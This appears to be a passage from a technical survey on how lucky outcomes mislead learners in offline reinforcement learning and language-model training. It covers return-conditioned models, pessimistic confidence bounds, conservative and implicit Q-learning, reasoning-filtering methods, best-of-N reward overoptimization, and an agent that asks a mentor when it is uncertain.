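A model can do badly even when given the best achievable target. In a gambling task devised by Paster and colleagues, a safe action always earns 1, a second action earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and a third averages even less. The policy that generated the data picked the three actions equally often. In two-thirds of the episodes that earned 1, it had taken the safe action, and in the other third it had taken the second action and got lucky. A model that reproduces these proportions earns (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17 on average. More data would not help, because it would only make the model's estimate of the proportions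 more precise.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived a limit on how much chance such a model can tolerate. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a task has H steps, and that the requested return decreases by each reward received. If every action has its usual result with probability at least 1 − ε, and at least a share α of the recorded episodes achieved the requested return, the model's average return falls short of the request by at most

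ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With H = 10 and α = 0.05, ε must be at most 1 in 2,200 to keep this bound below 1, out of a possible return of 10. In the running example, with payoffs divided by 20 to fit the range, ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1. The bound is then 2.2, which is uninformative because the return cannot exceed 1.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that a small amount of chance can cause large losses. Suppose a good action succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a bad one succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but the recorded policy took the good action only once in a hundred episodes. Successes with the good action are then as common as lucky successes with the bad one. A model asked for success picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50 per cent of episodes, while always taking the good action would succeed in 99 per cent. The model still does far better than the original policy,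 which succeeded in 2 per cent, and this agrees with Russo's result that imitating successes cannot lower the success rate.

### Averaging before choosing

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, labels each episode with the average return of similar behaviour instead of its own return. The method has three steps:

1. A neural network sorts the episodes into clusters. The cluster label should help predict which actions the agent took, but it should not help a second network predict how the environment responded. The two networks train against each other, so the first learns to remove information about luck from the labels.
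2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the current state and this average.

In the running example, wins and losses at B should end up in the same cluster, with an average return of 2, while episodes with A form another, with an average of 5. Requesting a return of 5 then leads to A, and no cluster has an average of 20 to request. Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal reveals nothing extra about the environment's random responses.

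They compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method that learns deliberately low value estimates from recorded data. They used three tasks: the gambling task, Connect Four against an opponent that on 20 per cent of occasions never places a piece in the rightmost column, and a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048. The highest possible average return in each task was 1.

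| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These averages come from three training runs each, using the best target return for the models that need one. The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, it never averaged more than 0.2. ESPER scores higher with either figure. In 2048, increasing the data from 5 per cent of the recording to the full 5 million frames did not improve the Decision Transformer, as the theory predicts, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested returns.

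ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment. Paster and colleagues warn that its training can be sensitive to settings and that its clusters vary between runs. ESPER also doesn't measure how much evidence supports each average, so one win in three trials of B can still mislead the learner.

### Later ways to keep luck out of the target

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) criticises ESPER for ignoring random rewards and for treating different behaviours as the same if their average returns match. ESPER's second network predicts only states, so if B's payoff were a random number that did not affect the next state, the clusters could still separate wins from losses.

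One method replaces the target return with a learned summary of the rest of the episode. Training penalises the summary for containing any information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and chosen action already provide. The summary can therefore record that the agent chose a gamble, but not that the gamble succeeded. For example, suppose one action earns 100 with probability 0.01 and another always earns 10. A model given a target return of 100 picks the gamble and averages 1, while a learner using the summary can compare the two actions' average rewards, 1 and 10.

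To act, the learner samples several summaries, estimates the average return for each, and uses the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues report much better results than the Decision Transformer in highly stochastic environments. But taking the highest estimate can bring back maximisation bias.

A model that predicts actions from returns can also be used to calculate an action's average return. Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier*, do this by combining the chance of the action given each return with the overall chance of that return. In the running example, the mentor earns 0 in 45 per cent of episodes, 5 in 50 per cent and 20 in 5 per cent. All the zeros and twenties come from B, so B earns 0 nine times out of ten and 20 one time in ten, an average of 2. This information misleads a learner asked for a return of 20, but it gives the correct value when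 the learner considers every possible return. Swerdlow and colleagues developed the method mainly to make better use of training data, not to guard against luck.

Other methods replace the return with the advantage, which is how much an action's expected return exceeds the average for its state. A correct advantage averages over luck. But *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) found that simple versions of this approach often choose actions with a lower advantage than requested. The paper's method changes both the training and how the model samples actions, and it outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods. The advantage is still computed from a value estimate, so any overestimation in that estimate carries over to the policy.

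### Language models that learn from their own correct answers

Selecting successes is also common in training language models to reason. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested an early method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, on arithmetic, school mathematics and common-sense questions. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question, and the method keeps the reasoning only if the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the method gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for new reasoning. It then removes the hints, trains the original model on everything it has kept, and repeats the process with the improved model.

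A model with 6 billion parameters trained this way reached 72.5 per cent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 60.0 per cent when it trained on the answers alone. Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank explanations for questions the model answered correctly both before and after the training. The raters were 30 per cent more likely to prefer the later explanations, which suggests that the reasoning improved as well as the answers.

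Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a model that guesses is right 20 per cent of the time, however bad its reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers supported by statements that were on topic but did not justify the answer. They left open how to filter out bad reasoning in tasks where guessing often succeeds.

Luck here differs from luck in a gambling task. Russo treats text generation as deterministic because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. A model that repeats its lucky reasoning will therefore get the same question right again. But the reasoning may fail on a new question, so its success rate is far higher in the training data than in general.

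### How filtering turns guesses into training data

If a model guesses at random on a question with four options, each attempt has a 25 per cent chance of being correct, and the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 per cent. A filter that checks only answers will therefore accept at least one solution for about nine out of ten questions on which the model is only guessing.

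The share of lucky guesses in the training data depends on how many solutions the filter keeps per question. Suppose the model always solves half the questions by sound reasoning and guesses the rest. If the filter keeps every correct attempt, it keeps eight solutions for each question the model understands and an average of two for each question it guesses, so 20 per cent of the kept solutions are guesses. If the filter keeps only one correct solution per question, perhaps to cover more questions, the share rises to 47 per cent.

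Questions that require a written answer are harder to guess, but correct answers can still come from bad reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40 per cent of the correct solutions from various language models before reinforcement learning. The share fell as training progressed. The paper concludes that flawed solutions help models improve quickly at first, but that rewarding them can later keep models reasoning unreliably. This complicates the case for removing every lucky success, since an imperfect solution may contain useful steps.

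*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identified six types of false positive (a correct answer with flawed reasoning) in a small language model's output. In one type, called miracle steps, the model arrives at a crucial step or the final answer without any reasoning that human readers could follow.

These studies measure how common flawed solutions are, not how much harm they do. The closest evidence of harm comes from STaR, where Zelikman and colleagues made the model's sampling more random to collect more correct answers. This produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. The resulting models were consistently worse, and in arithmetic the written calculations eventually became meaningless. But more random sampling also affected the rest of the training data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of lucky answers. There appears to be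 no published estimate of how much accuracy a model loses for each percentage point of lucky solutions in its training data.

### Checking steps and repeating attempts

One remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. In preliminary trials, *FAPO* used a 32-billion-parameter language model to find flawed solutions and treated them as failures during training. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* bases the reward on a rubric, a list of criteria for marking the solution. Either approach can reject a lucky answer after a single attempt, but training may reward any flaw that the checker regularly misses.

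Another remedy is to compare several attempts at the same question. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) keeps reasoning steps that appear in many attempts and removes rare ones, because most errors should not recur. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, first checks the answers and then favours questions on which the remaining attempts agree, treating agreement as a sign of reliable reasoning "rather than a lucky guess". Neither filter provides a confidence level.

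Agreement can also mislead when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found problems on which a mathematical language model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. A filter that also checks answers would remove those attempts, but a bad shortcut that usually leads to the correct answer would pass both checks.

A learner can test for guessing more precisely by using the success rate over repeated attempts. Requiring at least five correct answers in eight attempts, instead of one, reduces the chance that a four-option guess passes from 90 to 2.7 per cent. A learner could also require a 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the success rate to exceed 25 per cent. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for eight attempts is 0.43, so this rule requires six correct answers. Only 0.4 per cent of guessed questions would pass, well below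 the 5 per cent that the bound allows, because the inequality is cautious.

That caution would also exclude useful examples. If the model solves a difficult written problem by sound reasoning 40 per cent of the time and otherwise fails, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, but only a 17 per cent chance that at least five do, as the five-out-of-eight rule requires. The rule therefore removes many of the hard problems from which the model could learn most, whereas an accurate check of the reasoning would keep them.

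Repeated runs are most useful for agents that browse websites, use software or deal with people, because the same actions can succeed one day and fail the next. Checking an agent's reasoning can't show whether its plan worked only by chance. Over eight runs, a plan with option B's odds has a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 0.04 per cent chance of succeeding five or more times. No one appears to have published a count of how many successful agent runs in training data were lucky in this way, or a measurement of how much those runs harm the agents that learn from them.

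## Lower confidence bounds on recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner chooses a policy from a log of someone else's behaviour, without acting in the environment. It can't rerun a plan to check whether it worked by chance, so it never sees the disappointing results that would correct an inflated estimate. The theoretical case for pessimism is strongest here because an offline learner gets no new information whatever it chooses, whereas a learner that can act gives up information when it avoids an uncertain action.

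The pessimistic rule is to compute a lower confidence bound for every action and take the action with the highest one:

choice = argmax_i (X_i − b_i)

Here X_i is the average payoff of action i in the log and b_i is its margin. In the running example, A has no margin because the learner knows it is worth 5. After one win in three trials, B has a Hoeffding margin of 14.1 and, as before, a lower bound of −7.5, so the learner takes A.

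### A guarantee in three lines

Suppose that every average in the log lies within its margin of the true value μ_i. Let c be the action the learner chooses and j any other action. Then:

1. μ_c ≥ X_c − b_c, because the bound at c holds.
2. X_c − b_c ≥ X_j − b_j, because c has the highest lower bound.
3. X_j − b_j ≥ μ_j − 2b_j, because the bound at j holds.

The learner therefore loses at most 2b_j compared with action j. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this argument for the best action in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and regard it as folklore.

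The chosen action's margin no longer appears in the guarantee. If the log contains a thousand bad options that someone tried once each, their wide margins don't enter it, and a well-recorded good option still limits the loss. In the running example, A's margin is zero, so the learner loses nothing compared with A as long as B's bound holds. Adding options widens every margin, because all the bounds must hold at once, but going from one uncertain option to 10,000 only doubles the margins.

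A learner that chooses by the mean lacks this protection. The second step becomes X_c ≥ X_j, so the loss can be as large as b_j + b_c. The extra term, b_c, is the margin of the action with the highest mean, and an action with few trials is the most likely to have the highest mean by luck. This guarantee allows a loss of 14.1 relative to A, which is too loose to be useful because B can't be more than 5 worse than A.

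Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the trouble to what they call spurious correlation. For a single decision, the loss compared with the best action j splits into three parts:

μ_j − μ_c = (X_c − μ_c) + (μ_j − X_j) + (X_j − X_c)

The middle part averages zero, because j does not depend on the data. The last part is never positive, because c has the highest average. The first part would also average zero if the learner had picked c without looking at the data, but the learner based its choice on the same lucky or unlucky results. With three trials of B, the parts average 1.46, 0 and −0.65, which gives a loss of 0.81. Subtracting a valid margin makes the first part zero or negative, leaving only uncertainty about the best action, which no method can remove.

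### How well the log covers the best action

The guarantee is useful only if the log contains enough trials of a good action. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures this with a coverage coefficient, C*. For each pair of state and action, divide how often the best policy would visit the pair by how often the recorded behaviour visited it. C* is the largest of these ratios, and it equals 1 if the log records a perfect mentor. If there is only one state, C* is 1 divided by the best action's share of the log, so it equals 4 if a quarter of the records show the best action.

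The paper then compares three rules for a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1. The first picks the action with the highest average reward. The second picks the action that appears most often in the data, which is imitation that ignores rewards. The third picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound.

| Rule | Best action fills more than half of the log | Best action fills less than half |
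|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Loss can stay near 0.3, however long the log | Same |
| Most frequent action | Loss shrinks exponentially with the number of records N | No guarantee |
| Highest lower bound | Loss shrinks at least as fast as √(C*/N) | Same |

These rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Choosing the option with the highest average can fail even when the mentor is nearly perfect. Suppose the best option always gives a reward of 0.5 and appears 500 times in the data, while ten other options appear once each and give a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the ten gave a reward of 1 on its only trial and so has a higher average than the best option. With the margins that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, an option with a single trial has a lower bound of at most −1.2, while the best option has a lower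 bound of 0.40.

Imitation does even better in this case. If the best action makes up 80 per cent of a log of 100 records, the bound on the expected loss from picking the most frequent action is about two in ten billion. But picking the most frequent action would also copy a mentor's bad gamble, as behaviour cloning does.

It would be convenient if one choice of margin worked well for both kinds of log. Very wide margins turn the pessimistic rule into the most-frequent-action rule, and very narrow ones turn it into the highest-average rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single confidence level gets the best possible rate for both C* = 1.5 and C* = 6 when there is only one state. Oddly, the conflict disappears if there are two or more states and the learner makes one decision in each. The loss then shrinks as

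√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

where S is the number of states. This is the best possible rate for every value of C*. Even a perfect mentor's log may miss some states altogether, so imitation cannot beat S/N either. With 100 states and 10,000 records, the expression gives 0.01 for a perfect mentor and 0.11 for C* = 2.

Without pessimism, the usual guarantees need data on every policy the learner might consider. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, a pessimistic learner needs data covering only a single policy, and it can do nearly as well as any policy that the log covers well. This matters for a learner that watches a mentor, because a mentor's log rarely contains much besides the mentor's own behavior.

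### Carrying the margin back through several steps

In a longer task, a lucky outcome near the end can raise the value of every decision that leads to it. Jin and colleagues therefore subtract a margin at each step and pass the reduced value back. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards:

1. It estimates each action's value from the recorded rewards and the values already computed for the next step.
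2. It subtracts a margin Γ that covers the error in this estimate.
3. It cuts the result off at zero and at the largest total reward still obtainable.
4. It takes the action with the highest result and stores that result as the state's value.

Price and Boutilier's learner stores a mean instead, whereas here the lower bound itself travels back to earlier states.

If all the margins are valid, the total loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. If that path has 20 steps with a margin of 0.05 at each, the loss is at most 2. Margins on other paths don't affect this bound, however wide they are. The sum grows with the length of the path, so the guarantee weakens in long tasks even if the log covers each step equally well.

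To set the margins, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of each state and action. The margin is then wide for feature combinations that are rare in the log. In the simplest case, with a separate feature for every state and action, the margin is proportional to 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the log. If the log covers the best policy's path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes.

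The theorem holds however the recorded agent chooses its actions, even if it chooses them in response to earlier results. But the recorded rewards and transitions must fairly represent the environment, and they don't if failed episodes have been removed from the log.

The discount factor also affects how much data the learner needs. For discounted tasks, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss that grows as 1/(1 − γ)^2.5, while their lower bound for any method grows as 1/(1 − γ)^1.5. At γ = 0.9, these terms differ by a factor of 10 in the loss, or 100 in the number of records. The researchers conjecture that a pessimistic method can get the best dependence on coverage for every kind of log.

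*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, presents a pessimistic guarantee that goes beyond tables of states. It applies to values that are linear in known features, provided that a backup of any such value is also linear in them. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) covers learners that maximise average reward instead of a discounted sum, and again proves that the pessimistic estimate stays below the learned policy's true value. Neither result covers the large neural networks that most offline learners use.

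### Conservative Q-learning

A neural network has no count of visits from which to compute a margin. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lowers the values of actions that the learner favours more than the log does. It adds a penalty to the ordinary squared error of the Bellman backup:

α × (average value of the actions the learner favours − average value of the recorded actions)

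Training makes this sum small, so it pushes the first average down and the second up. The constant α sets how strongly. Kumar and colleagues prove that with the first average alone and a large enough α, every estimated action value is probably below the true one. Adding the second average weakens this guarantee. Some actions may then have inflated values, but the estimated average value of the learner's policy is still a lower bound on the true average. They accept the weaker guarantee because the second average reduces underestimation.

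For a single state and a table of values, the penalty has an exact solution:

Q(a) = average payoff − α × (learner's share of a / log's share of a − 1)

Suppose the log contains 30 trials of A and three of B, and one of the B trials is a win. A common version of the method computes the learner's shares from the values, giving higher-valued actions larger shares. With α = 1, A gets a value of 5.2 and B gets 4.4, so the learner correctly chooses A.

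But the formula uses each action's share of the log, whereas a lower confidence bound depends on the number of trials. If the log is a hundred times as long, with 3,000 trials of A and 100 wins in 300 trials of B, the penalised values stay the same and the learner still takes A. Hoeffding's margin for B falls to 1.4, which puts B's lower bound at 5.3, so a learner using that bound would switch to B. Kumar and colleagues recognise that the α needed for a valid bound falls as the data grow, so a learner that keeps α fixed becomes too cautious.

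The dependence on shares also causes trouble if the log mixes good behaviour with random behaviour, because an action's share of such a log is a poor guide to how good the action is. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested conservative Q-learning on mixtures of expert and random data from two simulated movement tasks, and the method's performance fell as the proportion of random data rose.

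Kumar and colleagues report that their method, conservative Q-learning, often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. Much of that evidence comes from tasks with little randomness, so it mainly shows that the penalty controls errors on actions missing from the log. Conservative Q-learning had mixed results on Paster and colleagues' stochastic tasks.

### Disagreement between networks

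Another approximation, similar to Soffair and Katz's method, lowers an estimate where several value networks disagree. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) applies this to recorded data, using an ensemble designed to keep its members different. The networks should converge on the same value where data is plentiful, but can differ where it is scarce.

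Disagreement among the members is a rough measure of uncertainty, and whether it reveals a lucky record depends on the data each member trains on. If all of them train on the same three trials of B, they can all estimate 6.67, leaving no disagreement. If each member instead trains on its own random resample of the three trials, their estimates have a standard deviation of about 5.4, and subtracting one standard deviation lowers B to 1.2. Disagreement can still vanish when a record is short and uniformly lucky. After three wins in three trials, every resample contains only wins, so the disagreement is zero, whereas Hoeffding's margin would still be 14.1.

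### Good actions and lucky transitions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine designed implicit Q-learning so that the learner never has to estimate the value of an action missing from the log (*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, 2021). They replace the maximum over all actions with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. At a setting of τ = 0.5, the expectile is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value in the data.

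Kostrikov and colleagues use two estimates to separate good actions from "lucky" transitions. They estimate an action's value as an ordinary mean over everything that followed it, so luck averages out, and a state's value as an expectile over the values of the recorded actions, so good actions count for more. Applying an expectile directly to whatever followed each recorded state would be simpler, but they point out that a high result might then come from a lucky transition instead of a good action.

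In the running example, suppose the mentor picks A and B equally often and the log is long. The direct method values the state at 8.2 with τ = 0.9 and at 17.2 with τ = 0.99, although no policy can average more than 5. The two-step method first averages B's results to 2 and then takes the expectile of 5 and 2, which is 4.7 at τ = 0.9 and cannot exceed 5 for any τ.

This removes the error that makes self-imitation and the return-conditioned models fail, but the method doesn't adjust for having few trials. If the log contains three trials of B, one of them a win, the mean is 6.67 and the expectile favours B. Implicit Q-learning does take the lower of two learned values during training, which gives some protection, though not at any stated confidence level.

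A small change in the method can also let lucky outcomes inflate the value estimates again. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that must reach any goal the user specifies. The value function they describe for this setting applies the expectile directly to the next state's value, the formulation that Kostrikov and colleagues had rejected.

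### A maze with random exits

*OGBench* (2024), a set of tests for offline goal-reaching, includes teleport mazes in which this kind of luck can mislead a learner. Two "black holes" send the agent to one of three exits, each equally likely. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) explains that one exit is a dead end, which penalises optimism based on lucky trips. A log of such a maze contains episodes in which a black hole served as a short cut, and a learner that trusts these episodes will get stuck on about a third of its trips through the black holes.

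Bae and colleagues call a path of this kind a "path mirage". Their method looks for places where the future branches and plans around them:

1. A transformer network predicts the next five actions and states from each recorded state. The less certain its predictions, the higher the state's score.
2. The method groups the highest-scoring states into clusters and uses one state from each as a landmark on a map.
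3. For each link between landmarks, it looks at all the places where recorded episodes went afterwards. If any of them cannot reach the goal, the link gets a very high cost or drops out.
4. It finds the cheapest route across the remaining links and follows it one landmark at a time.

They also train the value function on short segments, so an error at one branching point has less chance to spread.

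Bae and colleagues report especially large gains on long, stochastic tasks. But in one large maze without teleporters, their method reached 90 per cent of goals, compared with 91 per cent for HIQL, the learner it builds on. This suggests that the gains come from handling chance rather than from better navigation in general.

The method differs from a confidence bound in two ways that could matter in other settings. First, its score is high wherever the mentor's choices vary, even if the environment is perfectly predictable. Second, the way it handles dead ends doesn't depend on how likely they are. A link that led to a dead end once in a thousand recorded trips is as unacceptable as one that did so a third of the time, as long as the map separates the two outcomes.

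### Objections to pessimism

Margins built for the worst case can lead a learner to reject good options. If B won half the time, it would be worth 10, twice as much as A. With Hoeffding's margin and an observed average of 10, B would need 24 trials before its lower bound passed A's value of 5. With an observed average of 6, it would need 600. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, acknowledges that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even when their true value may be high.

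Part of this loss is unavoidable, because three trials are too few to show whether B is good or was just lucky. The rest comes from using bounds based on too few assumptions about the payoffs, and better bounds can reduce it. A learner with a reliable estimate that A is worth 5 also risks little by being too strict, since it can always choose A. If every well-recorded option is poor, having one to fall back on is worth much less.

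Xiao and colleagues raise a deeper objection to subtracting a margin for uncertainty. They compared rules that subtract the margin, ignore it or add it, and found that all three have nearly the same worst-case loss. Adding the margin favors uncertain actions, which seems pointless without a chance to explore, but comparing worst-case losses doesn't rule it out.

This result doesn't contradict the results on coverage, because the two analyses consider different worst cases. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials of each action and then let any action be the best one, including the one with the fewest trials. No rule can do well if the log contains almost no information about the best action. Rashidinejad and colleagues assume that the best action makes up at least a fraction 1/C* of the log, and pessimism uses that assumption.

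Xiao and colleagues also show that no rule is close to the best on every problem. In simulated bandits with 100 options, subtracting the margin worked best when the recorded behaviour concentrated on the best option or the tenth best. Adding it worked best when the log had very few trials of the good options and many of the rest. For example, if a log contains 300 trials of an option worth 2 and only three of an option worth 10, a rule that subtracts the margin will usually choose the first option, while a rule that adds it will usually choose the second.

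If the log covers a random half of ten options well and the others only once, pessimism has a tighter guarantee than optimism in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. With two options the figure is only 50 per cent. A competent mentor makes a tighter guarantee for pessimism more likely, because its log tends to cover good options. Xiao and colleagues also show that pessimism is nearly optimal if each loss is divided by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. This result follows partly from the choice of criterion, which discounts large losses wherever the log lacks information about the best option.

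Some newer work questions how much pessimism a learner needs, or whether it needs any. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the penalty with a Bayesian approach and proves that this has an advantage on some problems. A Bayesian learner averages over the environments that fit the data instead of preparing for the worst of them. How well this protects it from lucky records depends on its prior. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that the structure of the pessimism matters more than its amount. By contrast, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a pessimistic policy improved other offline methods on standard benchmarks.

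### Choosing among a language model's answers

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question, a second model called the reward model scores them, and the answer with the highest score is returned. The reward model learned from a fixed set of judgements, so its errors on unusual answers go uncorrected, like a learner's errors about rarely recorded actions. A larger N gives this method more chances to pick an answer with an inflated score.

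*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss is at least about 0.17 × ε × √N, where N is the number of answers and ε measures the reward model's typical error. Quadrupling the number of answers therefore doubles this minimum loss. The remedy is again a lower confidence bound. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives one for the learned reward and selects the answer with the highest bound. It proves that the loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

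Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a simpler measure of uncertainty. They train a small network on typical answers from the language model, and its task is to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. It should predict poorly on unusual answers. The selection then uses

score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters, training the predictor only on school mathematics questions from a set called GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct selections from 512 answers, with the highest percentage at any N in parentheses.

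| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 80.3 (81.3) | 81.1 (82.6) |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5 (11.5) | 11.9 (13.6) | 10.1 (12.3) |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 1.7 (17.3) | 22.1 (22.9) | 11.0 (18.5) |

With the reward model alone, selection eventually got worse on all three sets as the number of answers grew, and accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell sharply. The penalty prevented most of this loss on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. A similar network that predicted random features instead of the reward model's features was much less effective, reaching at most 74.9 per cent accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers.

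On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better alone than with the reward model. Without the reward model, the learner chose the most typical answer, so much of the gain on these sets came from ignoring a bad score rather than correcting it. Like agreement between answers, typicality is a risky guide when the model often makes the same mistake, because the predictor is trained on the model's own answers, right or wrong.

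Yu and colleagues designed their penalty partly in response to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, whose remedy keeps the selected answers, as a group, close to the model's usual ones. They argue that this treats all unusual answers alike and so discards some that are better. Their penalty distinguishes between individual answers, but it has no stated confidence level, and their proof that it beats ordinary best-of-N covers only a simplified linear setting.

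## Agents that ask a mentor when uncertain

An offline learner can do little with a short record except reject it. An agent that can consult its mentor can also hand over control for a step and watch what happens. If the mentor takes option B again, the agent gets a fourth trial, which Price and Boutilier's learner would have to wait for.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed such an agent for environments that never restart and may never repeat a situation. They support this idealised design with theorems rather than experiments.

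### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a list, possibly infinite, of world-models. Each one gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history and action. The agent gives every model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1.
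2. It values every plan by the lowest expected discounted reward that any kept model predicts for it.
3. It chooses the plan with the highest of these worst-case values.

Suppose the agent chooses between A and B at every step and considers only three models, in which B wins with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The models start out equally likely. After one win in three trials, their weights are 38, 58 and 4 per cent. B's average value is then 7.3, so an agent that averaged over the models would take B. With β = 0.9, the agent keeps the 0.5 and 0.1 models. B is worth 2 in the worse of these, so the agent takes A. With β = 0.5, it keeps only the 0.5 model, values B at 10, and takes B. A low β therefore makes the agent less cautious than averaging would.

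β works much like a confidence level, but it applies to whole world-models. A world-model predicts everything that follows an action, so the worst case includes uncertainty about later steps, which Price and Boutilier's test leaves out.

### When the agent hands over control

Pessimism alone could keep the agent on A forever, even if B were better. The agent therefore also keeps a weighted list of models of the mentor's policy, which it updates whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one mentor model and one world-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates X, the value of following that mentor in that world. It hands over control if

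X > Y + Z

Here Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own plan, and Z is a random positive number, such as one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Cohen and Hutter scale all values to lie between 0 and 1. The agent also hands over to the mentor if Y is zero, meaning every plan could turn out to be worthless.

On this scale, A is worth 0.25. If the mentor always takes B and has won one of three trials, the agent most often draws the world in which B wins half the time. X is then 0.5, and the agent asks the mentor when Z is below 0.25, which has a 12.5 per cent chance. Averaged over all three worlds, it asks on about 9 per cent of steps. Each question produces another trial of B. If B really wins only one time in ten, the losses soon reduce the weight on the two optimistic models, and the agent asks less often.

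### Performance relative to the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's to within any margin, however small, while the probability of asking falls to zero. They assume that the true environment is on the list of world-models, that the mentor's policy is on the list of mentor models, and that every reward the agent receives exceeds some fixed positive amount. B's payoff of 0 violates the last assumption, but adding a small constant to all payoffs satisfies it.

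The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the expected value of the mentor's policy kept exceeding that of the agent's by some fixed margin. The agent would then keep asking, and would see the mentor act for k steps in a row infinitely often. The plausible world-models would come to predict those stretches correctly. If the mentor gained its advantage within k steps, even the worst plausible model would predict it, and the agent's own plan would already include those actions. The advantage must therefore lie more than k steps away. This holds for every k, but discounting shrinks rewards that far away by a factor of γ^k, so for large enough k they are too small to account for the margin.

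The theorem uses the mentor's true value, so a lucky streak doesn't raise the standard the agent has to meet. The theorem doesn't specify how long the agent needs to meet it. Cohen and Hutter point out that no bound on the total loss is possible in a fully general environment, because some actions are traps.

The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, choosing heads earns 1, choosing tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

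### Unprecedented events

A second theorem covers events that have never happened, such as a kind of accident that the designers could not describe in advance. For any such event E, the probability that the agent never takes the action that first brings it about is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E

Here w_E is the prior weight of a "doom" model that matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. To ensure that the list contains this model, Cohen and Hutter assume that the list includes every world-model a program can run within certain time and memory limits, and that a program can recognise E within similar limits.

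Until E happens, the doom model and the true model make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. So if β is close enough to 1, the doom model probably stays among the kept models until E happens. While it is kept, any plan whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either picks a different plan or asks the mentor.

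This requires a very high β. If w_E is one in 100,000, β must be 0.9999999 to keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent.

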